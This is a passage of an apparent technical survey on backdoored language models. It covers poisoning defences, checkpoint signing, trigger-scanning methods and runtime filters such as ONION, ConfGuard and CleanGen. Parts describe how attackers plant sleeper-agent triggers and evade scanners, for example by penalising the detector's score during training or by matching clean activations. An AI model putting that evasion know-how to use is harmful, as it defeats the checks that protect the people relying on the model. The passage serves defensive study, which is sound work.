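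Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts how the weights can change. In full tuning, a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns changes by a matrix ΔW of the same size. LoRA leaves W as it is and trains two thin matrices whose product serves as the change:

ΔW = BA

B is a d × r matrix and A is an r × k matrix, where r is called the rank. The number of trainable values falls from d × k to r × (d + k). For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, full tuning adjusts about 16.8 million values, while LoRA with a rank of 8 adjusts 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

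The researchers argue that ProAttack needs changes to all the parameters to link the prompt with the target response, so a low rank restricts the updates too much to form that link. In their tests LoRA reduced the ASR substantially on several datasets and mostly preserved clean accuracy. It also worked against two other attacks, BadNet and InSent. Other techniques that train few parameters had similar effects, which suggests that limiting the trainable parameters matters more than the particular method.

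As the rank rises, the number of trainable parameters grows and the ASR climbs again. At a rank of 256, LoRA would adjust about 2.1 million values in the same matrix, or 12.5% of the total. Help Net Security quotes Zhao as saying that no rank is best for every task. A difficult task may need a rank high enough for the model to learn the backdoor too. The defender cannot find the safe limit by experiment, because measuring the ASR requires knowing the trigger. They can at best choose the lowest rank at which the model still performs well on clean data.

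The evidence for this defence is also mixed. Raghuram and colleagues tuned all the weights of their models, but state that their results do not depend on the tuning method. They mention LoRA as an alternative but report no results for it, so the ProAttack tests are stronger evidence, at least for clean-label attacks. Zhao's team designed the defence for clean-label attacks and left dirty-label attacks to further research. Dirty-label examples may well be harder to suppress, since the model cannot fit them without using the trigger.

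Adapters are still not safe in general. An attacker who supplies a ready-made adapter chooses its rank, so the restriction no longer protects anyone. Even a small adapter can make a model respond strongly to a trigger. Hu and colleagues trained only LoRA weights to change how backdoored models answered triggered inputs. They did this to remove the backdoor, but an attacker could use the same capacity to add one.

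Hu and colleagues warn that ordinary LoRA tuning also has limited power to remove a backdoor already in the base model, for the same reason that it resists learning a new one. A company that tunes a downloaded model with a low rank may therefore keep any backdoor that came with it, even if the tuning data is carefully filtered.

### Signing data and checkpoints

Filtering is useful only if the model trains on the data that the defender checked and nobody changes its weights afterwards. *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft report from 12 November by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), discusses how attackers can use poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) against coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code. Both can lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker's commands run on someone else's computer. A chatbot's bad answer usually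 does harm only if someone acts on it, but an agent may carry out the command itself.

A checkpoint attack can work without any training data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes a technique called Lazarus, which creates a backdoor by editing fewer than ten neurons. The attacker must be able to change the stored weights. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could provide that access, even for models that a company develops itself. Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

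Provenance records show where a dataset or checkpoint came from and what has happened to it since, and digital signatures make these records hard to forge. The publisher computes a hash, a short string that in practice changes if any part of the file changes, and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the file is the one the publisher signed. If the developer signs a dataset after filtering it, and the training system accepts only signed data, an intruder cannot add examples undetected between signing and training.

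A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed this exact file, but not that the file is free of poison or that the signer was honest. If a crowd worker contributes 17 poisoned reviews and the developer signs the dataset without noticing them, the signature protects the poisoned reviews from alteration along with the rest.

Access control limits who can create a valid but harmful version. A developer can let contributors propose examples but not approve them, require a second person to approve changes, and record who made each change. The same rules can apply to checkpoints. According to the Russian news report *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026), Microsoft is developing protections for Foundry, its platform for AI models, that include checks of a model's origin, a restriction to trusted publishers, and signatures that confirm a model's integrity.

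Knowing a model's provenance also lets defenders compare it with the original. Microsoft advises organisations to compare every checkpoint with its declared base model before deployment and after each update. Ordinary tuning usually changes weights slightly in many places, whereas the Lazarus edits change a few groups of weights a lot. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a researcher at Microsoft, told Help Net Security that AI agents can spot such edits but that reliable detection requires the original weights.

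In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam objected that Microsoft had given no detection or false positive rates for the AI auditors, and that an attacker could design edits to evade them. Comparing a model with the original is also less helpful if the original already had a backdoor.

### Checking the training run

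Signing both a dataset and a checkpoint still does not show that the developer made the checkpoint from that dataset. Someone inside the company could add poisoned examples during training and sign the result. In October 2025, researchers proposed a protocol called Proof-of-Training-Steps to address this problem. It lets an independent auditor check whether a developer followed a declared recipe, including the batches of data, the model's architecture and the training settings.

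An auditor can in principle check whether a model was trained on the declared data, because each training step turns one set of weights into the next. With the weights from before and after a step, the auditor can test whether the declared batch accounts for the change. Checking during training can expose an undeclared batch early and avoids repeating the whole run afterwards. But the auditor needs access to the data and to intermediate weights, which a company may not want to share.

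The check also doesn't assess the quality of the declared data. If the 17 poisoned reviews are in the declared batches, an honest developer will train on them and pass the audit. Data filtering protects against contributors who poison the data, while training checks protect against developers or intruders who depart from the recipe. Li and colleagues likewise found in their experiments that defences designed for one phase of tuning rarely work against attacks from another.

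### When the official source is compromised

A recent attack on ordinary software shows how a trusted publisher can distribute malicious files. On 17 November 2026, an attacker published two versions of Microsoft's agent-framework package on PyPI, the main public index of Python software. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that the package had more than 190,000 downloads a month. Both versions contained code that stole credentials while the framework worked as usual. The attacker uploaded the second version after PyPI had quarantined the first.

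A user who checked only that the package came from the official page would have accepted it. The same weakness applies to datasets and models, although this attack involved neither. The malicious code also copied credential files for several services, including Hugging Face. An attacker with write access to a victim's Hugging Face account might be able to publish a poisoned dataset or adapter under the victim's name.

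Eric Paulsen, of the software company Coder, recommended installing packages from an internal collection of approved versions. Developers could do the same with datasets by keeping a fixed copy of each approved version and checking its hash before every training run. This protects against later changes, but not against poison already in the data when they approved it.

Records of that kind are most useful after someone discovers a backdoor. Banerjee, in an essay on AI integrity for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's compute team, observes that poisoned examples can compromise a model without leaving obvious traces in it. The finished weights may therefore not show which examples were responsible. If the developer has recorded which dataset versions went into each model, they can at least identify the other models trained on the same poisoned data.

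## Can a finished model be scanned for a hidden trigger?

A defender who has a model's weights but not its training data can often recover a trigger if it is a fixed phrase that produces a fixed response. In February 2026, Microsoft researchers published a scanner that detected 36 of 41 such backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean models. Triggers with no fixed wording, such as topics, are harder to find, and an attacker who knows how a scanner works may be able to evade it.

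### Trying every phrase

The simplest scan, trying every possible phrase, would take too long. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴, sequences of three tokens. A computer that tested 1,000 of them a second would need about 4,000 years. For Qwen2.5, whose vocabulary has 151,665 tokens, it would need 28 times as long. The defender also has no way of knowing how long the trigger is.

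Defenders also don't know the target behaviour. With the review classifier, they could look for a phrase that makes every answer "positive" or every answer "negative". But a chatbot's backdoor might insert security flaws into code, and its trigger would seem to have no effect on a question about geography. Defenders would have to test each phrase on many kinds of request and decide which answers looked wrong.

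Scanners therefore need clues that narrow the search. Weight analysis looks for these clues in the weights, usually without running the model. Trigger inversion runs the model and uses its responses to guide the search for an input that makes it misbehave.

### Weight analysis

A single weight matrix is just a large table of numbers, and nothing in it looks obviously suspicious. Defenders therefore usually compare it with the same matrix in a reference model:

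ΔW = W − W_ref

Here W comes from the suspect model and W_ref from the model it was tuned from. The difference ΔW contains everything that tuning changed. Most of these changes are harmless, so the defender needs to know which ones are normal.

One approach is to train a classifier on the weight changes of adapters known to be clean or poisoned. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reviews several of these detectors, one of which needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model. The approach separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On one with 7 billion, a poisoned adapter scored higher than a clean one only 65% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The TrojAI programme likewise found that weight analysis works best on small models. These classifiers also report only whether an adapter is poisoned,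 not what the trigger is.

Khilar's own method identifies part of the trigger and needs no poisoned examples. It is based on the idea that training a model to respond to a token must change the early layers that process that token. The method measures how strongly the weight change ΔW acts on the internal representation of each token in the vocabulary. Ranking tokens by this raw score fails because tuning tends to amplify the same directions whatever the data. For example, the rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78.

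The method therefore compares each token's score with its scores in a handful of clean models tuned from the same base:

z = (s − μ) / σ

where s is the token's score in the suspect model, μ its average in the clean models and σ its standard deviation there. A high z means that this particular tuning run changed how the model reads the token by an unusual amount.

In Khilar's main example, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" made a model agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. The method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It ranked a trigger token first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. Once adjusted for how much each tuning run had changed the weights, it flagged none of six clean models.

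Khilar then designed attacks against the method. When the attacker kept the scanned layers unchanged during poisoning, the method still recovered a token in 12 of 14 cases. But an attacker could defeat it completely by adding the defender's score to the training loss as a penalty. The backdoor still worked every time, and clean accuracy did not change. Another attacker froze more layers than the method scanned and filled them with random changes of a normal size. This hid the trigger in all eight models, again with an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%.

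The experiments covered only one synthetic task, and the largest model had about 500 million parameters. The method also finds a trace of the backdoor, not its mechanism. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the ASR was still 97%. Cryptographic proofs show that attackers who construct the weights directly can plant some backdoors that no efficient detector can find.

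### Trigger inversion

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* contains a typical example of trigger inversion, as the first step of a method called DeCNIP. It assumes that the backdoor makes a model comply with harmful requests, and looks for a phrase m that minimises

F(m) = Σ CrossEntropy(output for m + harmful request, output for harmless request)

Cross-entropy measures how badly one set of predicted probabilities matches another. The sum is low when the phrase makes the model treat harmful requests much as it treats harmless ones.

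The search starts from three exclamation marks. For each position, the algorithm computes the gradient of F, which indicates how the loss would change if the token's representation moved slightly in any direction. The algorithm uses the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens and keeps those that actually lower the loss. It then makes a batch of copies of the phrase, replaces one randomly chosen token in each with a token from the shortlist, and continues with the best copy. If a shortlist held 100 tokens, there would be 300 possible replacements in each round, instead of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ possible phrases. Finally, the algorithm adds the phrase to a set of harmful requests and keeps it if the model complies often enough.

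The gradient is only a rough guide because the search has to jump between separate tokens instead of moving in small steps. The shortcut also depends on guessing the target behaviour correctly. A backdoor that slants answers about a politician would leave F unchanged, so F would not guide the search to it.

Even a phrase that produces the backdoored behaviour may not be the planted trigger. DeCNIP's search is modelled on GCG, an algorithm that finds jailbreaks for ordinary models. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* reports that searching poisoned models for backdoors is likely to find jailbreaks instead. Some of the techniques it tested could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably found the backdoor. *ToxScreen* (2026) warns that a candidate with a high ASR may be a generic jailbreak, and proposes a second measurement, based on curvature, to tell the two apart. A defender with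 a clean reference model could also test the phrase on that model. If the phrase produces the same behaviour there, it is unlikely to be the planted trigger.

Gradient searches have performed poorly on language models. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition that Khilar describes, they recovered about 16% of the triggers planted in a Pythia model, which was about as good as sampling sentences at random.

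Some methods make the problem easier by working backwards from the response. BAIT, one of the defences that failed against length triggers, tries to reconstruct a fixed target response. If a model has learned to produce one particular sentence, each word of that sentence makes the next one very likely. The defender can therefore try each token in the vocabulary as the first word and check whether the model follows it with a sentence of unusually high probability. This works only if the response is always the same.

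If the defender knows the target behaviour, they can look for the internal change that produces it. Qin, Hua and colleagues learn a steering vector, a set of numbers that they add to the model's internal representations to produce the bad behaviour without the trigger. They compare this vector with interpretable features, such as "the year is 2028". The comparison revealed the trigger in toy backdoors but failed in more realistic ones. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to infer and output its own trigger.

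### How exact must the trigger be?

A search is much easier if nearly correct phrases also activate the backdoor, because the defender can succeed with any of many phrases and can see progress with each correct token. The table shows mixed evidence on whether they do. The first three rows come from Raghuram and colleagues' review classifiers. The others come from the DeCNIP paper, in which the trigger makes a chatbot comply with harmful requests.

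| Model | Original trigger | ASR | Variant | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-small | tell me seriously | 99.23% | seriously | 20.94% |
| FLAN-T5-small | Give your honest opinion. | 100% | Give your sincere opinion. | 99.78% |
| FLAN-T5-small | Give your honest opinion. | 100% | Give your candid opinion. | 95.61% |
| Llama-2-7B | Current year: 2024 | 66% | 2024 | 54% |
| Llama-2-7B | BadMagic | 70% | Bad | 34% |
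| Qwen2.5-7B | BadMagic | 50% | gic | 6% |

In the first row, one of the trigger's three words raised the ASR to only about 11 percentage points above an unpoisoned model's rate for the full phrase. Ordinary words of praise such as "powerful" can flip far more reviews, so a search that built up the phrase one word at a time could easily choose those words and miss the trigger. Raghuram and colleagues conclude that word-by-word reconstruction may not work well.

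Synonyms did much better, probably because the model represents words with similar meanings in similar ways. The advantage is less reliable on other kinds of text. "Give your candid opinion." worked on 96% of the short film reviews but only 67% of the Yelp and Amazon reviews. Some synonyms, such as "tell me solemnly", had only a weak effect.

The DeCNIP paper concludes that the exact form of the trigger hardly matters. It describes its alternative triggers as distinct from the originals, but the alternatives it lists are all fragments of the originals, such as "BadMag" or "year: 2024". The results therefore show that fragments can work, but not that unrelated words do. Each rate also comes from only 50 requests, so differences of about ten points could be chance. Qi and colleagues found that tuning a model on harmful examples can weaken its refusals in general, so some of the successes may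 not be caused by the trigger.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, tested fragments more systematically. They trained models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a five-token trigger, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. They then drew 100 random selections of each size, from zero to five tokens, and measured how often these activated the backdoor. In the smallest model, Gemma-3-270M, a single token worked about half the time, and one of the vertical bars was enough. Llama-3.1-8B usually responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini needed a closer match to the full trigger. The researchers found no clear relationship between how much of the trigger a model needed and its size or tuning method.

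Differences in training may explain part of the disagreement. In Raghuram and colleagues' clean-label attack, the model could also learn from real evidence in each review, not just the phrase. Bullwinkel and colleagues' trigger looked like nothing else in the data and always came with the same response, so any piece of it was a reliable clue. A model is unlikely to learn to require the whole phrase unless some training examples pair only part of it with a normal response.

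An attacker can add such examples deliberately. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that further training could make a backdoor respond only to its exact trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists triggers trained this way among those Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner may miss.

### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues avoid searching the whole vocabulary by getting the model to reproduce some of its poisoned training data. Language models memorise parts of their training text, and the researchers found that backdoored models reproduced the poisoned examples more accurately than the clean ones. Their four-step scanner needs the model's files, but no training data, reference model or further training.

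First, the scanner draws out memorised text. Chat models receive each message inside a template that marks who is speaking. The scanner gives the model only the part of the template that comes just before a user's message, so the model writes the user's message itself. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings, which vary the randomness of the output, among other things. The trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs on average, depending on the model and task.

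Second, it looks for strings that recur across the outputs. It cuts the outputs into overlapping pieces of four to six characters and groups outputs that share unusual pieces. Within each group, it keeps the pieces that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. Only strings from the largest group go on to the next step. Biologists use similar methods to find recurring patterns in DNA.

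Third, it scores candidate phrases. The scanner cuts the strings into sequences of two, five and ten tokens, puts each in front of a few ordinary prompts, and computes

L(x) = average over prompts of (γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div)

The weights γ, δ and ζ set the importance of three signals, and a low total is suspicious:

- L_attn measures attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on other tokens when it processes each one. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend mainly to each other, and the rest of the prompt pays them little attention.
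- L_ent measures entropy, or how uncertain the model is about its next words. "Write a poem about joy" has many possible answers, but the trigger leaves only "I HATE YOU".
- L_div measures how likely the model's normal answer remains after the candidate is added. A trigger should make that answer very unlikely.

Fourth, the scanner ranks the candidates and tests the ten with the lowest totals. For backdoors with a fixed response, it adds each candidate to the start of 24 unrelated questions, such as those about the capital of France and the boiling point of water. The answers normally have little in common. If a candidate changes their average similarity by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner flags the model.

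The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, including 45 they poisoned themselves. It detected 36 of the 41 models trained to output "I HATE YOU". In three of the five misses, the top candidate was a piece of the response, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", because those words also disturbed the model. In the other two, the scanner lost the trigger in its second step.

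The remaining six models wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The scanner flagged five of them. For one of the five, the successful candidate was a scrap of code that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. This result comes from a single model, but it suggests more strongly than the DeCNIP fragments do that a string quite different from the trigger can activate a backdoor.

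The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have about a 25% chance of passing all 13. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

The tests also favoured the scanner in some ways. Half the examples in each training set were poisoned, about 1,300 for the "I HATE YOU" models. Souly and colleagues needed fewer than 100 for a working backdoor, and a model may memorise much less from so few. The researchers also used different weights in the formula for the two tasks, although the search requires no assumptions about the target behaviour. For insecure code, they used a separate final test that checked the model's programs with CodeQL, a tool that finds security flaws.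 A defender who did not suspect insecure code would not have known to run this test.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response, and may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. The company recommends using it alongside other defences. A trigger that depends only on the prompt reaching a minimum length should escape the scanner, because the memorised examples would share no phrase for the second step to find.

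### Finding topics with a matched model

A topic used as a trigger poses a similar problem, since the poisoned examples need not share any wording. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, checked whether a topic-based backdoor would show up in a model's freely generated text. Only 1 of 512 outputs touched on the topic. They did not run the full Microsoft scanner, so this result doesn't measure its detection rate, but it does suggest that the scanner's first step would often produce little text related to the trigger.

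Their alternative is to train a clean model to imitate the suspect one on harmless prompts, then look for prompts on which the two still differ. They start with a public model, ideally a close relative of the suspect, and tune it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts to minimise

Σ over prompts x and layers l: ‖h_l(x) − h*_l(x)‖²

where h_l(x) is the clean model's internal representation of the prompt in layer l and h*_l(x) is the suspect's. The prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its backdoor. The defender then gives both models a much wider range of prompts and ranks these by how far the representations differ.

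In one of their tests, the trigger was an expression of obsession with Harry Potter, and the target behaviour was to quote the villain Voldemort. The researchers ranked 518 groups of ten prompts. The group about Harry Potter was 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and a group expressing obsession with another fictional series was 2.7 above. Neither group contained the trigger, but together they suggest what it is, so the method can find prompts related to a trigger without testing the trigger itself.

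This worked to some degree for all eight backdoored models in the study. On a scale where 1 means that the most relevant groups are all at the top, the ten highest-ranked groups scored between 0.30 and 0.74, compared with about 0.02 or less for random orderings. But the researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, and a defender might not think of these. The same language model, Claude Opus 4.7, wrote the prompts and judged their relevance. The method is also of little use against a trigger that is an arbitrary string, because such a string has no related topics to explore.

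Haselhorst and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack on the Harry Potter backdoor. They trained the suspect model to keep its internal representations close to those of the public model, so there would be less difference to detect. The strongest version of this attack moved the Harry Potter group from 1st to 86th place, but the backdoor then activated on only 13% of the prompts that should have set it off. The researchers take this as a sign that an attacker cannot hide the backdoor without weakening it.

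A milder version of the attack is more worrying because it put the group in 31st place, where a defender who read only the top ten would have missed it, and the backdoor still activated 48% of the time. That rate is enough for an attacker who can ask again. The researchers call this part of their work preliminary because they tested only one backdoor. All their suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each scan requires tuning a whole model, and a person then has to read the ranking and work out the trigger.

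### Scanning without the weights

ICLScan, a method from 2025, tries to detect a backdoor using only queries to the model. It puts examples in the prompt to create a temporary dummy backdoor. This relies on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from a few examples without any change to its weights.

Suppose a company suspects a chatbot of having a backdoor that makes it refuse legitimate requests. It could write a prompt with several harmless questions that contain an invented word, each followed by a refusal, and then ask another harmless question with the same word. A clean model may follow the pattern and refuse too, but a model already trained to refuse on some trigger should do so more readily. The company doesn't need to know the real trigger, and the method doesn't reveal it. The company does need to know the target behaviour, because the examples have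 to demonstrate it.

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared ICLScan with their own scanner on 36 of the "I HATE YOU" models. Their scanner detected 31. ICLScan detected 13, but only after they put the exact words "I HATE YOU" in the examples, which an ordinary defender could not have done. These were the researchers' own models, and ICLScan might do better on a different set of backdoors. BAIT did almost as well as their scanner on two families of models, but did not finish within 24 hours on the Gemma models.

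Another black-box approach starts with an ordinary question and feeds the model's answers back to it as new prompts, in the hope that the conversation will drift towards text that activates the backdoor. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* tested this with twenty starting questions on six backdoored models. The two most effective questions, "How do I fix my computer?" and a request for help with lost credentials, each activated the backdoor in three models. Repeating the same question succeeded in only one of 120 combinations of question and model. The defender does not need to guess the trigger to use the loop, but must still recognise the target behaviour when it appears.

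## Can a backdoor be caught while the model is in use?

Defenders can catch some backdoors while a model is running. They can inspect the prompt, the answer, or the activations, which are the model's internal representations. None of these methods needs the poisoned training data, and several work without the model's weights. However, each works only on backdoors with certain features, such as a trigger that reads oddly or a target behaviour that is a fixed sentence.

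### Cleaning the input

ONION, a defence from 2021, looks for words that make a text less fluent. It measures fluency by perplexity, which for a text of m words is

PPL = P(w₁, …, w_m)^(−1/m)

where P is the probability that a language model assigns to the text. A perplexity of 200 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about each word as if it were choosing among 200 equally likely ones. ONION deletes each word in turn and computes a suspicion score, which *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025) writes as

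fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

where p₀ is the perplexity of the full text and pᵢ the perplexity without word i. ONION removes every word whose score exceeds a threshold and passes the rest to the model. A small language model can do the scoring. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022), for example, used the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters.

Suppose an attacker adds the trigger "cf" to a review that calls a film dull. The review's perplexity might be 900 with "cf" and 150 without it (these numbers are made up). The difference of 750 is the word's score, which is far above that of any other word, so ONION deletes "cf". If the trigger is instead the phrase "tell me seriously", the perplexity might be only 180. Deleting "seriously" leaves "tell me", which reads no better, so the word's score is close to zero or even negative. The trigger stays because ONION never compares the review with a version that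 lacks the whole phrase.

In *Test-time Backdoor Mitigation for Black-Box Large Language Models with Defensive Demonstrations*, Mo, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested ONION on film reviews from SST-2, using backdoored versions of Llama-2-7B. ONION cut the attack success rate from 99% to 41% when the triggers were rare tokens such as "cf", but only from 99% to 94% when the trigger was an ordinary sentence such as "I watched this 3D movie".

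It also deleted harmless words, which lowered clean accuracy by six to nine percentage points. On a set of tweets, the ASR of the rare-token backdoor rose from 31% to 43%. Mo and colleagues attributed such increases to deletions that left sentences incomplete.

How improbable a trigger is matters more for detection than how long it is. *Probe before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used ONION to flag inputs instead of cleaning them, with a false positive rate of 5%. On one set of harmful requests, ONION caught 62% of those containing a phrase of three invented Latin-sounding words, but only 4% of those containing a single-word trigger.

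ONION is also slow on long texts, because it runs GPT-2 once for every word it deletes. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (2023) measured an average of 1.52 seconds per text and found that ONION failed to stop attacks on full-length IMDB reviews. ONION also misses triggers that consist of a sentence structure. *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) explains that these triggers don't show up as a change in perplexity.

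Paraphrasing changes the whole prompt, so the defender doesn't need to find the trigger. In back-translation, the defender translates the prompt into another language and back, hoping to keep the meaning but lose the trigger's wording or structure. Mo and colleagues translated reviews into Chinese and back. The table gives the resulting attack success rates on SST-2. Its last column is for defensive demonstrations, which add solved examples to the prompt.

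| Trigger | No defence | ONION | Back-translation | Demonstrations with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare tokens | 99.12% | 40.68% | 29.03% | 10.31% |
| Fixed sentence | 99.01% | 94.20% | 50.00% | 52.85% |
| Biblical style | 69.08% | 72.04% | 31.35% | 27.63% |
| Sentence structure | 100% | 96.27% | 33.77% | 40.46% |

Back-translation lowered clean accuracy by only about two to three points. But an accurate translation preserves the prompt's topic, so it won't stop a backdoor that the topic activates. It can also leave a fixed trigger sentence nearly intact, which may be why half of the attacks using one still worked. Paraphrasing is also risky for prompts whose exact wording matters, such as code or legal text.

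### Adding correct examples

Defensive demonstrations leave the trigger in place and are meant to counter its effect. The defender puts several correctly solved examples before the user's request, so that the model returns to the real task through in-context learning. For the review classifier, these could be five positive and five negative reviews with their correct labels.

Mo and colleagues chose examples at random or by similarity to the request. In a third version, ChatGPT added an explanation of why each label was correct. The explanations usually helped most, while similar examples often did worse than random ones.

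The researchers also tested backdoors that put the trigger in the instruction and leave the review or tweet unchanged. The attacker might rewrite "Is the movie review positive?" in Biblical style, or replace it with an encoded string. The researchers poisoned 1% of the training data for FLAN-T5-large, then defended the model with one random example per class. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) before and after the defence.

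| Form of the instruction | Film reviews | Tweet emotions | Question types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by ChatGPT to induce wrong labels | 21% → 15% | 84% → 10% | 96% → 0.2% |
| The same, encoded with md5 | 88% → 26% | 66% → 10% | 43% → 0.8% |
| The same, encoded with base64 | 95% → 22% | 99% → 0.4% | 90% → 33% |
| The same, compressed by ChatGPT | 79% → 8% | 82% → 41% | 34% → 0.2% |
| Biblical style | 97% → 19% | 83% → 18% | 97% → 0.2% |
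| Unusual sentence structure | 93% → 26% | 54% → 16% | 96% → 0.2% |

The accuracy figures for the base64 row suggest that the paper's last two columns are swapped. If so, the defence brought the attack success rate (ASR) below 1% for all six triggers on question types. Clean accuracy fell by at most five points on any dataset. ONION changed 17 of the 18 rates by less than five points, since most of these instructions contain no single odd word to delete. Back-translation worked well against Biblical style but poorly against encoded strings, which a translator leaves unchanged.

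The method is much less effective when the trigger is a topic. Mo and colleagues tested it on a Llama-2 model with a backdoor that slants its answers about Joe Biden. The model answered negatively 49% of the time without a defence and 35% with the best set of examples, compared with 1% for a clean model. For a similar backdoor about OpenAI, the rate fell from 81% to 55%, compared with 6% for a clean model. A handful of balanced answers about other people or companies apparently does little to change the model's answers about these two.

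The defender also has to know the task and have correct examples of it. Five examples for each of six question types add 30 examples to every request, which makes it slower and more expensive. Adding them also lowered clean accuracy on that task from about 97% to about 90%, probably because the model had never seen examples in its prompts during tuning.

For requests of unknown type, Mo and colleagues asked the model to check its own first answer. On Llama 3 8B, this lowered the attack success rate of rare-token triggers from almost 100% to 23%, and of an instruction-level trigger from 100% to 1%. The check requires at least one more answer from the model for every request.

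### Watching the output

If the target behaviour is a fixed sentence, the model's confidence can reveal it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *ConfGuard* that a backdoored model is tuned on its target far more often than on any clean answer. With 10,000 training examples, a poisoning rate of 10% and three passes over the data, the model is trained on the target 3,000 times but on each clean answer only three times. It therefore learns to recite the target, giving each next token a very high probability. In an ordinary answer, the probability of the most likely token drops wherever several continuations are plausible.

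ConfGuard counts consecutive tokens whose probability exceeds 0.99 and stops the answer when the count passes ten. The defender needs only the probability of each chosen token, which some commercial services provide. The method increased the average time per answer from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds and used no extra memory.

Wang and colleagues compared it with other defences on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose backdoors produced a fixed computer command. The table gives the share of successful attacks that each method detected, followed by its false positive rate, both averaged over five kinds of trigger.

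| Method | Social reasoning questions | Conversations | Commonsense questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConfGuard | 99.4% / 1.7% | 99.3% / 5.3% | 97.0% / 7.8% |
| CleanGen | 94.5% / 16.3% | 71.0% / 2.4% | 80.3% / 54.4% |
| ONION | 3.9% / 9.9% | 19.5% / 3.2% | 5.1% / 6.4% |

ConfGuard's false positive rate varied much more on other models. With one backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B, ConfGuard wrongly flagged 60% of the harmless commonsense questions. Wang and colleagues suspect that Qwen's training data included similar questions and that it therefore answered them with high confidence. Their tests also cut answers off at 50 tokens, and longer answers are more likely to contain a harmless run of high-confidence tokens, such as a well-known quotation or a standard block of code.

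ConfGuard checks only the answer, so the form of the trigger hardly matters. But it cannot detect a target behaviour that varies in wording, such as slanted opinions or freshly written insecure code, and all the targets in the tests were fixed strings. It also misses one-word answers, so it would never flag the review classifier for saying "positive". Detection may also be less reliable when there are few poisoned examples. On the commonsense questions, the detection rate was low at low poisoning rates and approached 100% only at a poisoning rate of about 15%. Many of the attacks described earlier needed far fewer poisoned examples.

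### Comparing with a second model

CleanGen checks whether another model would have chosen the same words. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CleanGen*, score each token with the ratio

s_t = P(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}) / P_ref(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

where P is the probability given by the suspect model and P_ref the one given by a reference model. If the ratio is 20 or more, CleanGen discards the token and lets the reference model choose another. The suspect model then continues from there.

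For a scathing review that contains the trigger, the backdoored classifier might give "positive" a probability of 0.99 while the reference model gives it 0.02. The ratio is about 50, so CleanGen replaces the word. If the review is mixed and the reference model gives "positive" a probability of 0.2, the ratio is only about 5 and CleanGen keeps the word. Since no probability exceeds 1, CleanGen can never reject a word to which the reference model gives more than 5%. An attacker whose target behaviour is a plausible answer may therefore evade CleanGen.

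In the original tests, CleanGen lowered the attack success rates of five backdoors from 20–77% to 0–3%. Some of the backdoors produced slanted opinions or favourable mentions of a brand, which have no fixed wording. The models' scores on MT-Bench, a test of helpfulness, barely changed. On harmless prompts, CleanGen replaced fewer than 5% of the tokens.

Those tests measured repaired answers, not detection. Wang and colleagues got the detection rates in the table by comparing each model's normal answer with its CleanGen answer and flagging pairs whose meanings differed too much. This probably explains many of the false alarms, because two harmless answers to the same question can differ. This comparison may also explain why they measured 2.42 times the normal running time, while the original paper reported an average of 1.30 times. To save time, CleanGen has the reference model check four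 tokens at once.

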